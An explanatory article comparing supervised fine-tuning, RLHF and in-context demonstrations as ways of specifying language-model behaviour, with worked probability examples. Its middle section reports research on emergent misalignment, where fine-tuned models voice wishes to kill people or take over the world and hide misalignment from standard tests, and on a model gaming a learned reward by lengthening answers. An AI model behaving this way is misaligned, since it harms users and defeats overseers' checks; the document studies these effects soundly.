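# RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and in-context demonstrations compared as ways of specifying language model behaviour

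## What does it mean to specify a language model's behaviour with data?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its developers first train it to do this on an enormous collection of documents. They then try to get it to behave in a particular way, such as answering questions politely. Researchers call this second step alignment, and three methods for it are standard. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, to make a collection of example answers more probable. In-context demonstrations leave the weights unchanged and put the example answers in the prompt, before the user's question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's judgements about which of two answers is better, trains a second model to predict those judgements,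 and then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Developers specify a language model's behaviour with data when they collect examples or judgements and rely on the model to turn them into behaviour, rather than writing the behaviour down as instructions, as a programmer does in ordinary software. The dataset serves as the specification because it is how developers convey to the system which behaviour they want.

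In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) instead proposed filtering the model's output while leaving its weights and prompt unchanged. Their system replaces the dataset with a classifier, a program that sorts texts into acceptable and unacceptable. Whether a classifier can replace a dataset depends on what purpose the datasets served.

### Tokens, prompts and answers

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "It is a nice day." has six tokens, counting the full stop. Longer words are often split in two. For example, "learning" commonly becomes "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The prompt is the text that the model continues, and it is the only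 information the model has apart from its weights.

Given a prompt, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end.

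The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated with all the earlier tokens in place. For a prompt x and an answer y made of m tokens,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the US. The model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.8, then the comma 0.5, then "DC" 0.9, then the end marker 0.5. The probability that its whole answer is "Washington, DC" is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. When the model reaches "DC", it continues writing half the time.

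So for any prompt a model amounts to a probability distribution over complete answers, and there are a great many of those. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different strings of 100 tokens. No dataset covers more than a speck of that space. Four answers are enough to show how the methods differ, though. Imagine a user who asks for feedback on a weak business plan, and a model that can reply in only four ways:

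| Answer | Character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | candid and kind | 0.10 |
| B | candid and curt | 0.30 |
| C | flattering | 0.40 |
| D | insulting | 0.20 |

These invented numbers describe a model before any of the alignment methods is applied. Its developer would like it to produce A much more often.

The developer can change the temperature without any data. This setting sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before a token is drawn. A low temperature favours tokens that were already likely, so it helps only if the likely text is also the text the developer wants. Here the most likely answer is flattery, so lowering the temperature doesn't help.

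### Why good prediction is not enough

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. This first stage of training, called pre-training, adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log P(next token | earlier tokens) over the whole collection of documents, which for Llama 3 contained more than 15 trillion tokens. The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The average depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the text was good advice.

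Suppose 40% of the documents that open like our user's request go on to flatter the author. A base model that gives C a probability of 0.40 is then predicting correctly, and lowering that probability to suit the user would make the model a worse predictor.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". For example, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that a base model may respond to a question with a string of related questions. This is presumably because questions on the web so often come in lists. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes base models as behaving "erratically", which is fair from a user's perspective, though the behaviour is reasonably orderly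 when judged as text prediction.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the programming model Codex, predicts that a model trained to continue text will complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even if it could write better code from a better prompt. There is a good argument that greater capability will not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a stronger model is better at recognising what sort of document it is continuing.

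Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on human data and called them InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The judges were largely the same contractors whose preferences had gone into the training, but in a preliminary check, people who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Although these models are now old, the comparison shows that a model can behave more as people want than one over a hundred times its size.

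One hypothesis about where A, B, C and D come from is that a base model learns to imitate the many people who wrote its training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across one speaker's documents. Working out who is speaking makes the next token easier to predict, so next-token training rewards it. On this view, the four answers belong to four sorts of speaker already present in the base model, and later training builds one assistant out of fragments of many speakers. The assistant then gets its values from those fragments, including values that no developer asked for. Marks and colleagues have proposed a version of this called the persona selection model, in which later training picks out one character and refines it.

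It is unclear how far the hypothesis applies. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories absorb traits from characters who resemble an AI assistant, which broadly fits the hypothesis. But many of those traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The pre-training data is unlikely to have contained a coherent character with that habit, so later training seems able to add traits as well as select them.

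### Two kinds of data, and where they enter

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that shows the desired behaviour. A comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Zeng and colleagues illustrate both with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration pairs this question with a polite reply that apologises and promises a new date. The comparison adds a second answer, which advises the student to say he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The polite reply is labelled as the better of the two.

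For the business plan, a demonstration would be the user's request followed by the full text of answer A. A comparison might record that A is better than C.

A human expert usually writes each demonstration, though Zeng and colleagues note that a large, already well-aligned model sometimes does. A comparison only requires judging answers that already exist. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to do both. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and compared the models' answers to about 33,000.

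Demonstrations and comparisons also carry different information. A demonstration gives one response the developer wants, but no information about whether another response would be nearly as good or quite unacceptable. A comparison records which of two responses is better, though the developer might want neither.

The three methods use data at different places in the system. SFT changes the language model's weights to make the demonstrated answers more probable, and the change persists after training. In-context demonstrations go in the prompt and affect the model's behaviour only while they remain there. In RLHF, contractors' comparisons of answers train a separate reward model to give every answer a numerical score, and further training then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores of its answers. The language model therefore trains on the reward model's estimates of the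 contractors' judgments rather than on the judgments themselves.

Developers rarely use just one of these methods. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT first, then RLHF on the resulting model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists both among the processes that turn a base model into an assistant, along with training against a written specification of how the model should behave. We can therefore learn little from a finished product about what each method contributes, and need experiments that separate their effects.

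### Measuring how far a model has moved

All of these methods change the distribution over answers, so it helps to have a number for the size of the change. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution Q and an old one P it is

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(a) × ln( Q(a) / P(a) ),

where the sum runs over all answers a. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

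Suppose training moves the model from the table above to a new distribution with A at 0.40, B at 0.30, C at 0.20 and D at 0.10. A becomes four times as likely, so it contributes 0.40 × ln 4 = 0.555. B's probability is unchanged, so it contributes nothing. The probabilities of C and D each halve, so they contribute 0.20 × ln ½ = −0.139 and 0.10 × ln ½ = −0.069. The total is 0.347.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.277, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order of the distributions can matter a lot. If the new model never produced output D, D(Q ‖ P) would still be modest, but D(P ‖ Q) would be infinite.

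The KL divergence measures how far a model's output distribution has moved, but not whether the change is good. A shift towards insults can score the same as a shift towards candour. It is therefore useful for limiting change rather than for specifying the desired behaviour. RLHF commonly uses it to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, use it to keep the filter's interference with the model as small as possible.

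### The claim about classifiers

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a review of the field by control theorists, describes the filter as an add-on that acts on the model's token probabilities during generation and removes candidate tokens. It chooses which tokens to remove using a constraint function h, built from a classifier, which is zero or positive for texts in a safe set S and negative for all others. Miyaoka and Inoue call h the language-constraint function (L-CF).

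In Remark 3 of the 2024 paper, they write that the usual approaches use training datasets to train reward models in RLHF, to train the language model itself in SFT, or as examples in the prompt. These "datasets tell what the desirable texts and undesirable texts are." In their own system, "the role of the datasets is taken over by the L-CF", which they assume sorts texts into desirable and undesirable accurately.

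The first of those two quoted sentences is an oversimplification. A set of demonstrations contains desirable texts and, normally, no undesirable ones. A set of comparisons ranks texts, and a classifier separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. For the business plan, these give three different statements: "A is good", "A beats B, B beats C, C beats D", and "A and B are acceptable, C and D are not". None of them implies either of the others. You can't tell from the ranking which answers are acceptable, or from the classification that A is better than B. So if the classifier takes over a role, it is not quite the role that any of the three datasets had.

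"Taken over" could mean that the developer no longer needs a dataset, or only that the classifier now acts at the point in the system where the dataset used to. The second, weaker reading leaves open what went into the classifier. The extended version of 2025 omits the remark and seems closer to the weaker reading, since its conclusion concedes that designing the constraint function is about as hard as building a high-quality reward model for RLHF.

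Comparing the four methods means asking the same four questions about each. The first is who supplies the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. The second is what the data must contain for the method to work. If every demonstration concerns a good business plan, the data cannot distinguish honest praise from flattery. The third is what data of that form cannot express, however much of it there is. A million demonstrations of response A would still not rank response C against response D. The fourth is how much of the behaviour comes from the base model rather than the data. A thousand examples of kind, candid feedback on business plans contain nothing about bad poems, so whether the model flatters a bad poet depends on how its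 earlier training happened to connect the two cases.

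## What does supervised fine-tuning assume about its demonstrations?

SFT continues the next-token training that produced the base model, but on demonstrations instead of ordinary documents. Only the answers count towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The developer can convey the desired behaviour only through those answers, so the model's behaviour depends a good deal on who wrote them, which prompts they cover and how the model extends them to other prompts.

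### The loss and one training step

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y of m tokens, the loss is

L = −[ ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ].

The loss summed over the answer's tokens equals −ln P(y | x), because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. In practice, the software averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch.

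In one training step, the software runs the model on a batch of demonstrations and records the probability the model gave to each answer token. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The model always predicts the next token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else.

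The business plan example shows what a step does if we treat each of the four answers as a single token. The model computes a raw score for each answer, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. A training step on answer A raises A's score by the step size times (1 − P(A)). It lowers every other answer's score by the step size times that answer's probability. With a step size of 1, far larger than a real one, the result is:

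| Answer | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid and kind | 0.10 | +0.9 | 0.27 |
| B, candid and curt | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| C, flattering | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.30 |
| D, insulting | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.18 |

B lost probability even though it is an acceptable answer. Flattery lost a quarter of its probability, while insults lost less than a tenth. This difference arose only because flattery was more common to begin with, as the calculation doesn't depend on how bad an answer is.

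A real training step changes the scores only by changing the model's weights, and the same weights produce the answers to every other prompt. Training on business plans therefore changes what the model writes about poems. SFT would be useless on new prompts if its effects didn't spread in this way, but the spread also makes side effects hard to predict.

### What the best fit looks like

Suppose the demonstrators write answers according to a distribution E. The average loss over many demonstrations is

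−Σ E(a) ln P(a) = −Σ E(a) ln E(a) + D(E ‖ P).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how varied they are. Training can't change it, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) derives this for both single tokens and whole answers.

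Now suppose the developer collects ten demonstrations for the business plan, eight of A and two of B. The average loss is −0.8 ln P(A) − 0.2 ln P(B). It starts at 2.08 for the base model and reaches its minimum when P(A) is 0.8 and P(B) is 0.2, where it equals 0.50, the entropy of the demonstrators' choices.

C and D don't appear in the formula. If a partly trained model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B 0.18, the other two share the remaining 0.10. The loss is 0.61 whether that 0.10 goes to flattery or to insults. The base model and the details of training determine how it is divided.

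The demonstrators' distribution comes first in this divergence, so training penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to something they wrote, but only lightly for sometimes producing things they never would. Sun calls the resulting behaviour mass-covering. A model that can't fit all the demonstrations will spread its probability across them rather than concentrate it on the best ones. Sun concludes that SFT suits closed-ended tasks better than open-ended ones, and giving feedback on a business plan is a very open-ended task.

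### Demonstrators who can do the task, and examples worth copying

A model that fits its demonstrations as well as possible is, on average, only as good as the people who wrote them. If the contractors can't write responses that are both candid and kind, the model learns to imitate what they write instead.

Supervised fine-tuning also assumes that the model is capable of what the demonstrators do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call this assumption realisability and make it explicit in the main theorems of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* It can fail, for example, when an accountant's demonstration relies on tax rules the model has never learned. The loss then falls as the model becomes more willing to state tax rules confidently, whether or not it knows them.

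Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the bad ones. If one demonstration in twenty contains flattery, the model that best fits the data flatters users 5% of the time.

The same problem arises within a single answer, because ordinary SFT gives every token equal weight. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, describe several recent methods that give more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. These methods aim to protect abilities acquired in pre-training, which imitating unfamiliar text can damage. Gu and colleagues object that an unlikely token may be what the demonstration was meant to teach. They instead give more weight to tokens that the prompt makes likelier, which they identify by comparing the base model's probability for each token with and without the prompt. If answer A points out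 that the rent exceeds the projected sales, including the plan in the prompt should make the word "rent" much likelier but hardly change the probability of "the".

They report better results than ordinary SFT on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Whether the method would help with manner is less clear. A kind opening sentence would be about as likely without the business plan as with it, so the method would probably give it little weight.

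### How many prompts are enough?

A developer can't write demonstrations for every prompt that users will send. In the 2023 LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues argued that this hardly matters. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, and it became a competent general assistant. Their explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a thousand examples could be enough.

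More recent results suggest that the number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on the model and on what it is learning. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, to answer either adults or children. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and another model compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model 57.9% of the time after 500 demonstrations and 79.0% after 4,000. With 500, the win rate was 68.6% for children but only 46.9% for adults, which is no improvement. A few hundred examples seem to be enough to teach a style change as conspicuous as talking to a child. Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned on the same 4,000 demonstrations, won only 50.1% of the time.

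This is evidence against treating 1,000 demonstrations as a general figure, though it isn't a direct test of LIMA, since the models were far smaller and had already gone through instruction training.

### The model's own mistakes

During training, the model continues text written by a demonstrator, but in use it continues its own text. Suppose a model fine-tuned on candid reviews begins its feedback with "What a fantastic idea!" No demonstrator wrote that, so the demonstrations include no example of how a candid reviewer would continue. In the base model's training text, more flattery usually follows such an opening, so the model may well produce it too.

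Researchers in imitation learning, the field that trains robots and self-driving cars to copy experts, call this compounding error. Their name for the equivalent of SFT is behaviour cloning. Suppose a model has a probability ε of departing from the expert at each of H steps, each step is worth one point, and a departure forfeits all the remaining points. A departure at the first step costs H points, at the second H − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most

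ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε at 0.001, this comes to about 5 points out of 100 for a 100-token answer and about 500 out of 1,000 for a 1,000-token answer, so an answer ten times as long can lose a hundred times as much. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that losses really can grow this way, even in an environment with only three states.

The classic remedy is DAgger, an algorithm from 2011. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on the expert's answers. The upper bound on the loss then grows only in proportion to H, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little additional loss. For a language model, contractors would have to continue the model's own half-finished answers, which is a lot of work.

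Foster and colleagues argue that behaviour cloning works better than its reputation suggests. The older analysis counts individual wrong steps, whereas the logarithmic loss used in SFT adds up over the whole answer and so limits how far the model's distribution over complete answers can be from the expert's. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the model's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most on the order of R ln|Π| / n, where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of candidate models. The length H does not appear in this bound, but if every step earns a point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to length, as with DAgger.

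The proof requires that one network handle every step, as in language models, and that the candidates include the expert. The bigger limitation is that when an expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can return if every step earns reward, unless mistakes can be corrected with little loss of reward. Human writers vary a great deal, so this exception applies to human-written demonstrations, the case that matters most here.

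Their experiments are also less reassuring for text than for other tasks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow appreciably as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In the task closest to language, one small transformer learned to close nested brackets in the right order, and a second, trained on the first one's output, did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex network, and an indirect measure of complexity, based on the size of the weights, did rise with length. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't cleanly confirm the theory on anything resembling text.

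A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the model on its own answers, known as on-policy data. However, Gu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can't learn from answers it hardly ever produces. Demonstrations can show it behaviour it would almost never try on its own.

### When the model learns more than the developer intended

Even flawless demonstrations don't specify what the model should do on prompts outside the dataset, because behaviours that agree on the dataset's prompts have the same loss.

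In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how common the effect was.

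Demonstrations of insecure code are consistent with at least two behaviours. The model might learn to write bad code when asked for code, or to be the sort of assistant that harms its users. Either would make the training answers likely. Researchers still disagree about why models sometimes move towards the broader behaviour, though the persona hypothesis would lead us to expect it.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure version wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of the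 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Across all the models, the effect correlated with size (r = 0.67). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, because insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters.

Training on bad advice misaligns models more than training on bad code. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated prompts after training on medical, financial or sports data. The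 medical result is a little less surprising because Schreiber and Goldstein's test includes questions about human safety, a subject close to reckless medical advice.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to remove such overlap by excluding test questions from the same domain as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the effect. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score.

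Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. This conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein less than it seems, because none of the eight models exceeded 70 billion parameters and the earlier correlation came mostly from models above 200 billion. The two studies also agree that insecure code has little effect on how smaller models answer the usual questions. The average misalignment rate across the eight models was zero on Betley's original eight questions. But discriminatory answers still rose by 0.18 on the same 0-to-1 scale, an effect that did not show up on the original questions.

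Low rates of misalignment also need careful interpretation because they may have more to do with the strangeness of the training data than with any malice in it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, found misaligned answers in 5.88% of coherent responses after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52% after training on scatological ones. They cite a rate of 4.01% for insecure code in another study.

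Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from training for too long. In the runs where insecure code caused it, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed that point in one run after 8 of 40 steps, or roughly 1,000 examples, so stopping there would have avoided the misalignment. Medical advice is a counterexample to their claim, because the misalignment appeared after 39% of the task and stopping early never preserved 90% of the task.

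Training a model on good demonstrations after bad ones can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. When they added a system prompt about coding, which made the questions look more like the original training data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

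The training loss gives little indication of whether a model will become misaligned outside the narrow data it was trained on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. The model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Much of what a model learns from a narrow dataset therefore seems to depend on the model rather than the data.

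### Demonstrations as evidence about a reward

SFT trains the model to copy demonstrations, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses them as evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The developer looks for a way of scoring answers numerically (a reward) under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice, and then trains the model to score highly. In principle, the reward can also score answers that nobody demonstrated.

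Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, derive a reward from SFT. They score each answer by ln(P_SFT / P_base), which is high when fine-tuning made the answer more likely, then train the model further to raise that score. With Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 with SFT alone to 32.4.

For the business plan, the method gives B a negative score even though a fifth of the demonstrations were B. A's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.80, so its score is ln 8 = 2.08. B's fell from 0.30 to 0.20, so its score is ln(2/3) = −0.41. Further training would push the model away from B. That suits this developer, but nothing in the demonstrations implied that B was a bad answer.

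In a different approach, called PARED, Wiliński and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. In our example, with equal numbers of demonstrations and base-model answers, an ideal classifier would give A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, B 0.40, and C and D both zero. The comparison also shows that the model produces C and D and the demonstrators don't, but it still doesn't show which of the two is worse.

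PARED's classifier uses only eight features of each answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. It could rank insults below flattery if the insults scored lower on harmlessness. But that ranking wouldn't come from the demonstrations alone, because the developer chose the harmlessness feature and the other model supplied the score.

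With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone won 72.1% of comparisons with the original Qwen model, less than SFT's 79.0%, but PARED applied after SFT won 85.8%. With 500 demonstrations, PARED won 64.6% alone and 65.5% after SFT, while SFT alone won 57.9%, so a learned reward may be most useful when demonstrations are scarce. On Gemma, PARED after SFT reached only 61.8%, while directly maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9% without learning any reward from the demonstrations. The evidence also relies on a single model as judge and on demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 rather than humans.

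Training on a learned reward also carries a risk that plain copying doesn't, because the model can exploit the reward's errors. When the researchers trained the classifier once and then left it fixed, it scored longer answers as more like demonstrations. After SFT, the model's average answer therefore grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually scored the model's answers higher than real demonstrations. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers during training kept the average near 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the fixed classifier.

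## What do demonstrations in the prompt assume, and how much can they do?

When a developer puts demonstrations in the prompt, the model receives several example questions with answers, followed by the user's question, and continues the text as usual. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates in-context learning with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". This is odd because OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 to learn from examples in a prompt, and ordinary documents rarely look like this one.

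### Working out who is speaking

Xie and colleagues start from the documents used in pre-training. A biography tends to go on being a biography, so a model predicts better if it works out early what kind of document it is continuing. They call the hidden property that holds a document together a concept. On their account, examples in a prompt work the same way, as evidence about which concept produced the text:

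P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts learned in pre-training. Bayes' rule gives the last factor. A concept's probability after the examples is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability it gives to those examples.

For our purposes, the concept is the sort of person who is writing. Suppose the base model's four answers to the business plan come from three sorts of speaker:

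| Speaker | Weight | A, candid and kind | B, candid and curt | C, flattering | D, insulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatterer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Troll | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mixed in these proportions, they reproduce the base model's probabilities. A, for instance, gets 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

The developer now adds demonstrations on other subjects, such as a poem or a CV, each with a candid but curt answer. The coach writes such an answer with probability 0.6, and the flatterer and the troll each do so with probability 0.2, so each demonstration triples the coach's odds. After three demonstrations, the weights are proportional to 0.25 × 0.6³ = 0.054 for the coach, 0.004 for the flatterer and 0.002 for the troll. The coach's share is 0.054/0.060, or 0.90.

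| Curt demonstrations | Coach's share | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A more than tripled even though none of these examples was kind, because the only speaker who is ever kind is also the one most likely to be curt. In the previous section's simplified fine-tuning calculation, a training step on B would have lowered A.

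But more or better demonstrations can't raise the probability of A above 0.40, because that is how often the coach writes A. A single demonstration of A is enough to reach 0.40, because it rules out the flatterer and the troll. Fine-tuning on eight As and two Bs could raise the probability to 0.80. In this account, prompting selects among behaviours the model already has, whereas fine-tuning can produce a coach who is kinder than any in the training text.

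Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that the wanted concept was learned in pre-training and is distinguishable from the others. A concept is distinguishable if each example adds more information about it than the strangeness of the prompt removes. A prompt that lists people's nationalities is strange because a biography moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from one person's nationality to another person's name. Each curt demonstration above adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the log odds on the coach, so the strangeness must subtract less than that. Even if the concepts are too alike to meet this condition, longer examples reduce the error.

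The proof assumes that documents are generated by hidden Markov models, a much simpler process than human writing, and that the network has learned their distribution perfectly. In experiments on artificial documents of this kind, larger networks learned better from examples in the prompt even when they were no better at predicting the training text, a result the theory doesn't explain.

### Does the account fit real models?

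If a model is a Bayesian predictor, its prediction should stay the same on average when it first generates the next few examples itself, because those examples contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and researchers can check it without looking inside the model.

In the three-speaker mixture, the probability of A stays the same on average after the model writes one letter. The probability of A starts at 0.10. It rises to 0.20 if the model first writes a B, which happens 30% of the time, and to 0.40 if it first writes an A, which happens 10% of the time. After a C or a D, it falls to zero. The average is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.10.

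Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this check on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. After 50 coin-flip outcomes, most models passed when generating 25 more, but failures were more common when generating 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, which seems right in the strict sense. The looser claim, that examples shift weight from one sort of speaker to another, could still be true despite some incoherence in long runs of synthetic data.

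More recent work keeps the looser claim but changes how evidence grows with the number of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say particular statements. They filled the prompt with up to 128 earlier answers from one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. As they added examples, the probability of an answer that matched the persona followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly at around 50%, then levelling off. A Bayesian formula in which the evidence from N examples grows as N^(1−α), rather than as N, predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

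Later examples therefore count for less than they would in an exact Bayesian calculation with independent examples. If α were 0.5 for the business plan, three curt demonstrations would count as √3, or about 1.7. The coach's share would be 0.69 instead of 0.90, and A would be 0.28 instead of 0.36. The ceiling would still be 0.40. Many processes produce S-curves, so the good fit is better evidence that the formula describes the behaviour than that it captures the mechanism behind it.

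There is also some evidence from inside the networks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that as first-person statements from one of three personas accumulate in the prompt, the model's internal state moves towards the direction associated with that persona, which ends with an average weight of 0.96. But nobody knows the correct Bayesian probability for a real pre-trained model, so this can't confirm that the weights are right. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model predicted text written in an unannounced role better as the text went on, though the paper calls its Bayesian reading of this speculative.

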